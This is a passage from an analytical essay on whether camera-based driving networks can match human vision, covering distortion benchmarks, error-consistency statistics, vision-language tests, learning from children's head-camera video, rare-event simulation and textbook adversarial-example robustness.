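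By 2021 the gap had narrowed considerably. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, found that the best networks, which had trained on far larger collections of images, matched or beat people on most of the study's sets of distorted images. It was unclear why. The networks may have become better at handling unfamiliar images, or they may have seen similar distortions in training, because large web collections contain plenty of blurry, noisy and badly compressed photographs.

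Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, tried to separate the two explanations. They invented six distortions so artificial that even web-scale collections should contain almost nothing like them:

- A mosaic replaces each small tile of the photograph with another picture of similar color.
- A glitch effect shifts horizontal strips and color channels out of place.
- Bent vertical lines replace the whole image.
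- Circles, stars and squares cover parts of the object.
- Patches from other images, pasted on like stickers, hide parts of it.
- A checkerboard makes neighboring squares much brighter or darker.

Fifty-eight models and 19 students classified the images. The students completed 11,400 trials in a dark laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to look at each image and another 2 seconds to pick one of 16 categories, and they earned bonuses for good scores. These conditions were much better than those of 2018, when people saw each image for only 200 milliseconds.

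On mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, the best models were about level with the best person, although people beat every model when the vertical lines were strongest. On stickers, shapes and checkerboards, the best models were well ahead. The comparison slightly favors the models because it picks the best performer for each distortion separately, from three times as many models as people. No single model had to do well on every distortion, and one strong model, a large network trained on web images, named 88% of the checkerboard pictures correctly but only 25% of those with stickers.

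Li and colleagues then trained that same model further on more than 336,000 pictures with the six distortions.

| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| None | 99.8% | 99.2% |

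The model misread 75.4% of the sticker pictures before training and 32.6% afterward. The best achievable error on these pictures is therefore at most about 32.6%, so at least about 43 points of the model's original error came from processing rather than missing information. Li and colleagues suspect that the retrained model relied on cues that people don't use, but this estimate holds whichever cues it used. A network's poor performance in strange conditions is therefore weak evidence that its camera recorded too little. This kind of training has limits, because engineers have to know about the strange condition in advance.

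### Whether they make the same mistakes

Two observers can be equally accurate and still fail on quite different pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a score for this called error consistency, which they based on an older statistic, Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures that both observers get right or both get wrong. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is what their accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ would produce if their errors were unrelated:

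$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Suppose that two observers are each 90% accurate and agree on 88% of the pictures. That sounds like close agreement, but two unrelated observers would agree on $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$ anyway. So

$$\kappa = \frac{0.88 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.33$$

Suppose two observers each misread 10 out of 100 pictures, and 4 of those pictures are the same. If their errors were independent, they would share 1 mistake on average, and if their errors were identical ($\kappa = 1$), they would share all 10. When both observers have the same error rate $e$, the chance that one misreads a picture the other has misread is $e + \kappa(1-e)$, which is 40% in this example.

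In LAION-C, the error consistency between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as in the 2021 study, even though the models had become much more accurate.

The score is noisy. Its standard error is roughly

$$\frac{1}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}\sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{obs}}(1-c_{\text{obs}})}{N}}$$

for $N$ pictures. With 600 pictures, the average number that each LAION-C participant judged, the 95% range for the example above runs from 0.19 to 0.48. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) estimates such ranges by repeatedly resampling the data, and concludes that the gap between people and machines is probably real but that the score is too unstable to rank one model above another.

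Error consistency also depends on how hard the pictures are. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed a large set of human answers to distorted pictures and placed every distortion on one scale, according to how far it lowered people's accuracy. Blur, for example, could then be compared with low contrast at equal difficulty. The analysis set aside pictures on which people were only guessing, since those answers contain no human pattern to match.

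Convolutional networks, an older design that builds up an image from small patches, made more humanlike mistakes on moderately difficult pictures than vision transformers, a newer design that relates distant parts of an image directly. On very difficult pictures, the transformers' mistakes were more humanlike, and under heavy blur or noise the convolutional networks' consistency with people fell almost to zero. Models trained on images and text together were the most consistently humanlike, but none agreed with people nearly as much as people agree with each other. A network that makes humanlike errors in mild conditions may therefore make errors quite unlike people's in severe ones.

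People and networks also differ in the direction of their mistakes. In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) reanalyzed the 2018 answers to see whether observers confused each pair of categories more often in one direction, such as mistaking cats for dogs more often than dogs for cats. Among people, 71% of pairs showed some imbalance, averaging 4 percentage points, compared with 54% of pairs and an average of 14 points among networks. The networks' errors tended to concentrate in a few categories, such as "bottle" for ResNet-152. Training networks on distorted pictures made their imbalances smaller but not as widespread as people's.

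The 71% includes any imbalance, however small, so some of it is probably random variation. Most of the networks are also old. But Caglar and colleagues also tested 15 modern designs, and every family was more lopsided overall than people were.

A lopsided pattern of errors could matter a great deal in a car. If degraded images push the car's network toward "empty road", the car will hit things, which is much worse than the needless braking caused by a bias toward "obstacle". A simple accuracy score would be the same in both cases.

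Networks can make different mistakes from people without being worse than them, and the third premise only requires a network to do the job as well as a brain. In driver assistance, different mistakes are an advantage, because an attentive person will catch more of them. But they also make it harder to infer how a network will perform from how people do. Human driving is reassuring partly because people cope with situations in which nobody has tested them. If a network got its scores the way people do, we could expect it to cope with many of those situations too. Otherwise, that expectation has much less support, and engineers have to test the network in each condition that matters.

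Li and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that the best models now combine several kinds of cue, so disrupting one no longer makes them fail. High scores on six very different distortions support this, but the model that scored 88% on checkerboards scored only 25% on stickers, so a good network can still do very poorly on a particular distortion.

### Questions that people find easy

LAION-C makes pictures hard for both people and models, while several benchmarks from late 2026 collect questions that people answer easily. These benchmarks mostly test vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and reply in text.

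*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 questions about images, covering tasks such as reading text, tracing lines, judging orientation and counting. It includes only questions that three people independently answered correctly and that nobody could answer from the text alone. The best of eight models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6%, and no model solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions. The scoring was generous, because a question counted as solved if any of three tries was right.

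But these scores are a poor measure of how often models misread ordinary scenes, because Su and colleagues also removed questions that models had already mastered. Suppose a model answers 9,500 of 10,000 everyday questions correctly. If the designers remove 9,000 of those 9,500, the model scores 50% on the remaining 1,000, although it answered 95% of the original set correctly. People score close to 100% by construction, because the designers kept only questions that all three people answered correctly. The size of the gap between people and models therefore comes mostly from how the questions were selected.

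Selection can't produce pictures that ordinary people read without trouble and that every model gets wrong. An earlier round of testing, before an update to GPT-6 Astra, found 461 such pictures, which all eight models got wrong in all three tries. In one example, a speech bubble contains the misspelled word "cirto". The four models Su and colleagues examined read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", every time, presumably because that is what such a bubble would normally say. In another, a cartoon fox faces the viewer but looks to the left, and all four models answered every time that it was looking at the viewer. Drivers use gaze direction to judge whether a pedestrian has noticed them. Su and colleagues caution that such examples don't establish how common these failures are. Counting probably matters less on the road, since a driver needs to know whether there are people in the crosswalk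 but rarely exactly how many.

Gaps of this kind can also close quickly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that are easy for people, built from ones that at least one of five models had failed in May or June 2026. By November, the five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to answer correctly and consistently across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Among all 18 models, the difference between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

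Some drop is expected from arithmetic alone, because four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time are all right only $0.97^4$, or 89%, of the time. In driving, where a network checks the scene many times a second, repetition can help if the errors are independent. A network that independently missed a pedestrian in 3% of video frames would miss the same person in five frames in a row about once in 40 million times. But misses often aren't independent, because whatever makes a network overlook someone in one frame, such as an odd posture or an unusual coat, is usually still there in the next. The 461 pictures that eight models each got wrong three times are failures of this kind, and running the models again doesn't correct them.

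In Humanity's First Exam, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped far less with visual questions than with questions about text and symbols. This counts against the third premise, because it suggests that better reasoning doesn't automatically improve visual perception.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to what drivers do. Its 522 questions are about things that a picture or video clip implies without showing, such as what happened just before, what is about to happen, or whether a car would fit between two parked ones. Reviewers screened the questions in three rounds for agreement among people, not for failure by models, so the scores are easier to interpret than HumanSightBench's. People got 93.1% right, while the best of 25 models, again GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%. All but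 two of the models did worse on video than on still images. The paper attributes 53% of the failures to perception, and errors about size and fit were the most common on questions about what will fit where.

GPT-6 Astra also wrote an average of about 2,900 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning before each answer. Even at 1,000 tokens per second, that would take nearly three seconds, and a car at 65 mph covers 84 meters in that time. A driving network has to answer far faster, so it can't be the same kind of model working in the same way. These results are evidence about what today's strongest general models can see. Driving networks might be better or worse at the parts that matter on the road, because they train on driving, which doesn't require understanding why someone has stopped running after a bus.

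*GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can assemble fragments into a whole, such as seeing an animal in a few black and white patches. Eleven models named 78% of the animals in ordinary photographs but averaged 19% on figures that were fragmented or hidden in other scenes. Seven people averaged 66% on a sample of these figures, and variation among so few participants can't easily explain a gap this large. Many of the images are puzzles that no driver will meet, such as words worked into the shapes of a landscape, but recognizing a cyclist from the parts visible between parked cars uses some of the same skill.

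### How long people get to look

Whether a model counts as better than people depends on how the people were tested. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by having 153 participants answer questions about 960 pictures. Most questions offered two options, so guessing would score 50% on them. Participants saw each picture either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and they read the question either before or after the picture.

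| Viewing time | Question | People's accuracy | Consistency of one person with the rest (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ms | after the picture | 66.9% | 0.37 |
| 80 ms | before and after | 68.7% | 0.39 |
| unlimited | after the picture | 75.8% | 0.51 |
| unlimited | before and after | 81.0% | 0.63 |

Of 20 models, 13 outscored people who saw the images briefly without knowing the question. Only 6 outscored people who knew what to look for and could take their time. So for 7 models, whether they outscored people depended only on the viewing conditions. The most accurate model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 93.5% and beat people in every condition.

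Few benchmarks give enough detail for readers to notice this. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports that introduced tests of this type. Of these, 52 gave no human score, and only one stated a time limit for its participants. Published human scores can also be hard to reproduce. On V*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures, the published human accuracy is 99%, but the participants in HumanVQA reached only 61% even with unlimited time, probably because they saw each picture at a fixed size and couldn't zoom in. HumanSightBench let people zoom, which gave them an advantage that drivers don't have.

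Kang and colleagues recommend showing the question first, allowing unlimited time, giving people and models the same options, and reporting all viewing details. They also recommend letting people zoom when small details matter, or saying plainly that the display limited them. This is a sensible standard for general models.

For driving, the right viewing condition for comparing people with networks depends on the hazard. A driver waiting to turn left knows what to look for and has several seconds, which is close to the unlimited condition. When a child runs out from behind a van, the driver gets something more like the glimpse, often only at the edge of vision. A network that outperforms people given a glimpse, but not people given time to search, might therefore respond better than a driver to sudden hazards and worse at a complicated junction. A claim of human-level performance needs to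 specify the viewing condition as well as the type of driver.

The last column of the table also affects how to interpret the low error consistency in LAION-C. In HumanVQA, the closest match between any model and people was about 0.4, well below the 0.63 between people who searched at leisure but slightly above the 0.37 between people who only got a glimpse. People's mistakes aren't very consistent either when they have little time. A model's score of 0.3 is a sign of unusual processing only if people under the same conditions agree with each other considerably more than that. Xu and colleagues found such a difference for distorted photographs, so I still expect the gap to be real, but a raw figure overstates it.

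### From naming objects to driving

The tests on distorted photographs support part of the third premise. On LAION-C, the best models match people at recognizing objects through distortions that were almost certainly absent from the models' training data. This result makes it hard to maintain the general claim, which was reasonable in 2018, that networks fail as soon as pictures stop resembling their training data, whereas people don't.

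But naming an object is a small part of driving. The object in these tests is usually large, and the answer is one of 16 words. A driver has to notice things without being prompted, judge how far away they are and how they are moving, predict what they will do, and respond in time. The tests also weight all errors equally, so mistaking a cat for a dog counts as much as missing a cyclist. And they use still pictures, while a car has video, which should make many of its tasks easier because moving objects stand out from their background.

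The tests also can't measure error rates as low as driving requires. If a system makes no errors in $n$ independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about $3/n$. LAION-C contains about 131,000 pictures, so even a perfect score would show only that the error rate is below about 1 in 44,000, at that confidence. In practice, the models get a sizable share of the harder pictures wrong. The best models in Humanity's First Exam reach 97% accuracy, which is below the 99% needed for the second of Dolgov's nines.

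Tests of driving models on rare road scenes avoid some of these problems. Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset, from 2025, contains about 4,000 short clips of situations that together make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving. A model sees views from eight cameras around the car and proposes a path for the next few seconds. Its score depends on how close that path is to paths that human raters judged good. This tests what a car should do, which is much nearer to the third premise than asking for a label. But the recording stays the same whatever the model proposes, so the score can't show whether a small mistake would have led to a crash or been corrected. It also doesn't measure how well people would have driven from the same camera images.

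Britain's hazard perception test could fill the second gap. Learner drivers watch 14 video clips and click when they see a hazard start to develop, scoring more points the earlier they respond. Researchers could show recordings from a car's own cameras to careful and competent drivers and to the driving network, with separate sets for night, fog, rain and low sun. Both would have the same input, including its glare and missing detail, and researchers could convert the difference in their response times directly into meters of stopping distance.

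## How much visual experience people and models learn from

A 17-year-old starting driving lessons has already spent about 93,000 waking hours looking at the world, assuming an average of 15 hours a day. Learning to drive adds very little to that. According to the British government's driving agency, people who pass their test have had an average of about 45 hours of lessons and 22 hours of private practice. For a 17-year-old, that is about one hour for every 1,400 spent awake. Even so, US drivers aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers, partly because they are inexperienced and partly because they take more risks.

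A driving network has far more experience of roads than the learner does, and hardly any of anything else. Musk wrote in January 2026 that safe unsupervised driving would need roughly 10 billion miles of training data. At an average of 30 mph, that is 333 million hours, about 3,600 times the learner's waking life. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, said in October 2025 that its cars could supply 500 years of driving every day. But most of that driving is uneventful and the video of it never leaves the car, so fleet mileage is a poor guide to how much video the network trains on.

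Even if a camera delivered exactly what an eye does, the network and the driver would interpret it using very different experience. This doesn't change the best achievable error, but it does change the processing gap. If a learning method $A$ turns experience $D$ into a driving rule $A(D)$, then

$$R(A(D)) = R^*(S) + \text{gap}(A, D)$$

An engineer can shrink the gap by changing $D$ or $A$. One view is that more data and larger models will be enough. Another is that people learn differently from networks, partly because of evolution, and that networks will have to change how they learn. Researchers have tested these views by training networks on video from cameras that children wore on their heads.

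### From a billion years to a few

Orhan (2021), in *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, trained networks without labels (self-supervised learning) on 1,301 hours of video, about 500 of them from three young children and most of the rest from films. Orhan then gave the networks 13 labeled examples of each of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and tested them on new photographs. An answer counted as right if the correct category was among the network's five best guesses. People score at least 90% on this test, and the networks scored about 43%.

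To estimate how much video would close the gap, Orhan trained the networks on smaller portions of the video and extended the trend. Each tenfold increase in video added about the same number of points to accuracy. The estimates imply that one algorithm gained about 7 points per tenfold increase and the other about 4.6, and both needed about 47 more. The first would need nearly seven tenfold increases, or about 0.9 million years of video, and the second about ten, or 1.4 billion years. The 95% range for the second estimate runs from 30 million to 300 billion years. When Orhan doubled the number of labeled examples, the estimates fell to 6,400 years and 2.3 million years. Because the estimates are so sensitive to the test, they are useful mainly as evidence that these particular networks were learning very inefficiently.

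Two years later, *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity* (Orhan, 2023) reached a very different conclusion by increasing network size and image resolution along with the hours of video. Orhan trained 78 models on up to 4,971 hours of video, about 10% of it from children and most of the rest from adults wearing cameras. The projections below assume that all three grow together, by a factor of 4 for ordinary photographs and 25 for distorted ones.

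| Test | Hours of video | Fewer labeled examples | More labeled examples | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, measured | 4,971 | 59.8% | 71.4% | at least 90% |
| Ordinary photographs, projected | 20,000 | 83.5% | 93.6% | at least 90% |
| Distorted photographs, measured | 4,971 | 28.0% | 39.0% | 72.3% |
| Distorted photographs, projected | 124,000 | 45.0% | 70.6% | 72.3% |

Twenty thousand hours is under four years of waking life, so the projection for ordinary photographs is within the range of human experience, though only with the larger supply of labels. Robustness needs much more video. The 124,000 hours in the last row are a third more than our learner has been awake, and even then the network would score slightly below people. Orhan also found that with the smallest network and images, reaching human level through more video alone would still take 1 million to 100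 million years. Most of the improvement since 2021 therefore depends on larger networks and sharper images, and the human-level scores are still extrapolations.

### What a few hundred hours can teach

Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, tested what networks can learn from existing video by training them on 137 to 194 hours from each of three children. Across nine tests of recognizing and outlining objects, the networks averaged 65% to 70% of the score of a similar network trained on all of ImageNet. An untrained network reached 19%. However, the child-trained networks relied more on backgrounds, probably because few of the objects in their videos appeared in many different places. A self-driving car trained only on cyclists in city streets might have trouble recognizing them on a country road for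 the same reason.

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured more directly how much narrow experience hurts performance. They trained a network to match video frames with the words spoken at the time, using 61 hours of recordings from one child, about 1% of the child's waking hours over the recording period. They then tested whether the network could pick which of four pictures matched a word.

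The network trained on one child's recordings was right 61.6% of the time on scenes from the child's life, close to the 66.7% scored by CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. On pictures of isolated objects against a white background, the network scored 34.7% and CLIP scored 99.4%. Guessing would score 25%. Testing only on familiar scenes would have made the two models look about equally good. Some of the network's errors came from coincidences in the child's life. For example, people mostly said "hand" while the child was playing with sand, so the network associated the word with sand. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (Vong and Lake, 2025) repeated the experiment with about 500 hours of recordings from three children and found that networks could learn words from each child's recordings.

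Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result from a harder test. In *EgoBabyVLM*, they trained two kinds of model on 863 hours of children's video and used new pictures to test the models' grasp of words and grammar. The models scored 53.6% and 50.5%, where guessing would score 50%. The same models scored 66.5% and 61.9% after training on a similar number of captioned photographs. Unlike captions, which describe their pictures, parents' speech is often about things that are out of view.

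Loose matching may not be the whole explanation, because when Lin and colleagues deliberately mismatched three quarters of the captions, the better model still scored 61.2%. Either much less than a quarter of what the children heard matched what they saw, or something else about the video, such as blur or repetition, also made learning harder. Driving data has a similar weakness. A recording shows that the driver slowed down, but not whether the reason was a child at the curb, a pothole or a phone call.

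Networks can learn about space and motion without words. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) gave a network one video frame and a tenth of another frame from a fraction of a second later, and trained it to fill in the rest of the second frame. To do this well, the network has to take the appearance of things from the first frame and their movement from the few visible patches of the second. Researchers can then find an object's outline by shifting one patch of it and checking what else the network moves with it.

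After training on 868 hours of video from children, the network judged which of two points was farther away with over 90% accuracy when given two views of the scene. It also rivaled several systems trained on human labels to track motion or outline objects. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well on most tasks. Drivers need these skills, but the network doesn't learn to categorize objects. It also takes only two frames as input, so it can't keep track of a pedestrian who has walked behind a van.

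### What a recording leaves out

Children choose what to look at, which makes video from their viewpoint easier to learn from. *Toddlers’ Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self‐Supervised Object Learning* used eye trackers to record where toddlers looked during 12-minute play sessions. Networks trained on the area around the toddlers' gaze learned to recognize objects from different angles, while networks trained on adults' views did significantly worse. Toddlers look at an object for a long time while turning it in their hands, so they see it from many sides. A head-camera recording preserves some of the benefit of these choices, but a network trained on it can't pick up or walk around an object it can't identify.

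Acting also teaches an animal what its own movements do. In a 1963 experiment, Held and Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark, except for a few hours a day in a kind of carousel. One kitten walked and pulled the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The walking kittens learned to avoid a steep drop and to put out their paws as a surface approached. The carried kittens didn't until they had spent some time moving about freely.

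Networks that learn only by copying recorded drivers have a related problem. Suppose a network makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $T$ decisions. If it recovers at once, it makes about $\varepsilon T$ mistakes in all. But a mistake can put the car somewhere the recorded drivers never went, such as halfway out of its lane, where the network has no examples to copy. If it then keeps making mistakes until the end of the trip, the expected total is roughly

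$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t) \approx \frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, a network making 1,000 decisions would average about 0.1 mistakes if it recovered from each one, but about 50 if it never recovered after the first. Real networks usually fall between the two. Fleet data helps because a supervising driver who takes over provides an example of how to recover. Video recorded from a child's viewpoint lacks this advantage because it contains no record of muscle movements.

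People also start with whatever evolution built in. The human genome can hold at most about 750 megabytes, while Orhan puts the number of connections in the visual parts of the brain at around 100 trillion. Genes therefore can't specify each connection, but they could specify a good way of learning. Even a good learner needs the right kind of experience. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that newborn chicks raised with line drawings as their only objects still recognized objects no better than chance after more than 100 hours, whereas chicks raised with textured objects learned to recognize them from new angles.

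### More data or a different learner

Orhan's 2023 projections are the best evidence in these studies for the view that scale is enough. The web-trained models that matched people on distorted photographs also support it, although they were trained on far more pictures than any child sees.

However, *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022) compared 146 children with adults and networks, and found that children as young as four to six were already almost as good as adults at recognizing distorted pictures. It estimated that they had needed relatively little visual experience to get there. But *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* cites research in which recognition in clutter, noise and unusual lighting didn't reach adult level until at least age 10. A ten-year-old has been awake for about 55,000 hours, so experience may still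 account for a good deal of human robustness.

Aw and colleagues' test of simple physics, such as what happens when a hand pushes one object into another, gives the clearest comparison. V-JEPA 2, a leading video model, scored nearly 100% in most categories after its usual training on more than a million hours of internet video, but did much worse when trained only on children's video. Aw and colleagues' network scored nearly 100% with either. Their network also did substantially worse on other tasks when they hid patches evenly across both frames instead of mostly in the second. *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective* (2024) likewise found that models trained on moving video recognized objects more accurately and robustly than models trained on the same video as separate still images.

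A worse learning method can match a better one if it has much more data. Carmakers have plenty of data on ordinary driving, so an inefficient method is probably good enough for that. It isn't good enough for events that hardly ever happen, because there is so little data on them.

### Rare events and simulated driving

A larger fleet records more rare events, but it also has more kinds left to find. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of dangerous situation, and each occurs on average once every 10 billion miles. The chance that a fleet has never encountered a particular kind after $M$ billion miles is $e^{-M/10}$.

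| Miles recorded | Kinds never seen | Average distance between unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 368 | 27 million miles |
| 20 billion | 135 | 74 million miles |
| 30 billion | 50 | 201 million miles |

US roads have about one death per 80 million miles driven. After 10 billion miles, this imaginary fleet would still meet entirely new kinds of situations about three times as often as those deaths occur. Many of these encounters would end well, because a network can often handle a situation that resembles one it has seen. But most kinds the fleet had met would appear only once or twice in its data, and a network that learns as slowly as Orhan's did could learn little from so few examples.

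Engineers also have to find those examples. Cars can save video when the driver brakes hard or takes over, which captures many useful moments. But if neither the driver nor the software detects a kitten in the dark, nothing triggers the car to save the clip.

Simulation lets engineers produce rare events on demand and train a network on the results of its own actions. Lu and colleagues at Waymo (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a driving network on more than 100,000 miles of human driving and then in simulation, with penalties for crashes and for leaving the road. In the most difficult test situations, it failed over 38% less often than a network trained only to imitate human driving.

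*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple, 2025) trained a driving network without any human driving data. The network learned from about a billion simulated miles in traffic made up of copies of itself. It beat earlier systems on three driving benchmarks and averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. This is strong evidence that simulated practice can replace recordings of human driving for learning decisions such as when to merge or yield. The simulator gave the network the positions of the other cars, so the result provides no evidence about learning to see.

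Networks can also learn from generated video. In February 2026, Waymo introduced a model that generates matching camera and lidar data for scenes its cars have rarely or never encountered, including a tornado and an elephant in the road. In the announcement, Waymo didn't give a figure for how much this improves its driving. The generated data also has to match what each sensor would record. If it shows a pedestrian in fog more clearly than a real camera would, the network will learn to expect detail that real cameras don't capture.

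## Deceptive images and signals

Bad weather degrades a camera image in the same way whatever software reads it, but an attacker can search for the change that the software handles worst. A network with a low average error may therefore still be easy to fool. Human-level robustness covers hostile conditions as well as unusual ones, so tests for it need to include deliberate attempts to cause mistakes.

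In the standard test, the attacker takes an image $x$ whose correct label is $y$ and looks for the change $\delta$ that maximizes the loss $L$ of a network $f$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

The condition under the maximum means that no value in the image may change by more than $\varepsilon$. A color image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. A common limit is 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3%, which people barely notice. If the network mislabels $x+\delta$, the altered image is an adversarial example. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still labels correctly after the attack. An attack program may miss a change that would have worked, so the true robust accuracy may be lower than the measured figure.

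### Why tiny changes add up

Imagine a very simple classifier that multiplies each value in the image by a weight, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. To push the total down, an attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. If each value moves by $\varepsilon$, the total falls by

$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|$$

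An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, brightness runs from 0 to 1, and a photograph of a cat scores 0.5. Moving every value by 0.03 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by $0.03 \times 0.01 \times 3{,}072$, or about 0.92, and the answer changes to "not a cat." Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only $0.03 \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{3{,}072}$, or about 0.017.

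The attacker's advantage over random noise is therefore $\sqrt{n}$, which is 55 for this image and 388 for one of 224 by 224 pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed this explanation in 2015. Deep networks aren't linear overall, but many are close to linear over such small changes. This near-linearity also explains why good performance in random noise is little evidence of good performance under attack.

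The attacker in this example knows the network's weights. An attacker who doesn't know them can design the change against a different network, and it often works on the target network too.

### What fools people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether image changes that fool neural networks also fool people. They designed changes to fool ten networks at once, after adding a layer to each that blurred the outer parts of the image much as the eye does. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by bursts of visual noise, and chose between two labels, such as cat and dog.

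Participants made more mistakes with these pictures than with control pictures, which had the same change flipped upside down. The flipped change degrades a picture about as much but hardly affects networks. In some trials, neither available answer was correct. For example, participants might see an airplane altered to be classified as a dog and have to answer "cat" or "dog." They chose the attack's target more often than chance, so the changes influenced which answer they gave as well as making the pictures harder to see. The changes were up to five times the usual size limit, yet they generally didn't fool people with unlimited time.

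In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found a much weaker effect without a time limit. Nearly 400 people in each of three experiments compared two altered versions of the same picture, deciding, for instance, which of two pictures of an omelet looked more like a cat. In one experiment, with changes of at most 2 steps out of 255, participants chose the version that matched the attack's target 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that wasn't used to design the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. When people only had to name the object, they made few errors even with changes of 16 steps.

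Researchers disagree about how similarly people and neural networks interpret adversarial images. Zhou and Firestone argued in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people can anticipate how machines will label these images. Dujmović and colleagues replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the agreement between people and machines was weak and came partly from educated guesses based on features such as color. When they controlled for the choice of images and answer options, agreement fell to near chance.

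People are much harder to fool than networks are with images designed against networks. But the usual comparison is uneven, because the network faces an attack tailored to it and the person doesn't. Nobody can read out a brain's weights and use them to design the worst possible image for that person. The 52% and 85.3% figures avoid this problem because the attack in both cases was designed against a different system, and the gap is still large.

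### Robust accuracy since 2024

The main defense is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the network throughout its training so that it learns to give the right labels anyway. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues used it to reach 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, up from a previous record of about 71% (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024).

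They also trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted curves to the results. The curves flatten near 90%. Reaching that level with the methods of the time would take about $10^{30}$ calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end processors.

To find out why robust accuracy would stop at 90%, three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to label the 2,629 test images on which the attack had fooled the best network. They judged that the original object was no longer recognizable in 727 of them. In 39% of the 727, the attack had created such a clear picture of something else that most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Assuming people would label the other 7,371 test images correctly, their average score on the whole test would be 90.46%.

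The 90% estimate comes from only three researchers, and it doesn't measure how well people would resist an attack on themselves, because the attack targeted the network. But the experiment shows that 100% is the wrong goal for this test. Without the 727 images, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, so a substantial gap remains.

Progress since then has been slow. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 networks from RobustBench, the standard public ranking, with networks that had no adversarial training. The best CIFAR-10 score was 75.28%, and none of the 98 networks in that category was newer than 2024. On ImageNet's larger photographs, a network in a 2026 study by Reznik and colleagues reached 62.3%, even though the attack could change each pixel value by only half as much.

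Making a network more robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered pictures. The network with the 75.28% score labels 93.6% of these pictures correctly, while the best ordinary network labels 99.5% correctly, so the robust network makes about 13 times as many errors. Part of this difference comes from the networks' designs, but Bunzel found an average gap of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 even between networks of the same or similar design.

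If an ordinary network fails on every attacked picture, as undefended networks nearly always do in this test, then on the figures above the robust network makes fewer errors overall only when attackers alter more than about 7% of all pictures. Attacks on cars are surely far rarer than that, so the robust network isn't automatically safer. A carmaker might still accept some loss of accuracy, because an attacker would choose the moments when a mistake is most dangerous.

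### Whether scale or human-like vision helps

More training data helps only slightly. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered images in plainly visible ways, such as adding colored geometric masks, pasting in objects and shifting the artistic style. They set no limit on the size of these changes, so the results belong partly with the earlier discussion of distorted photographs.

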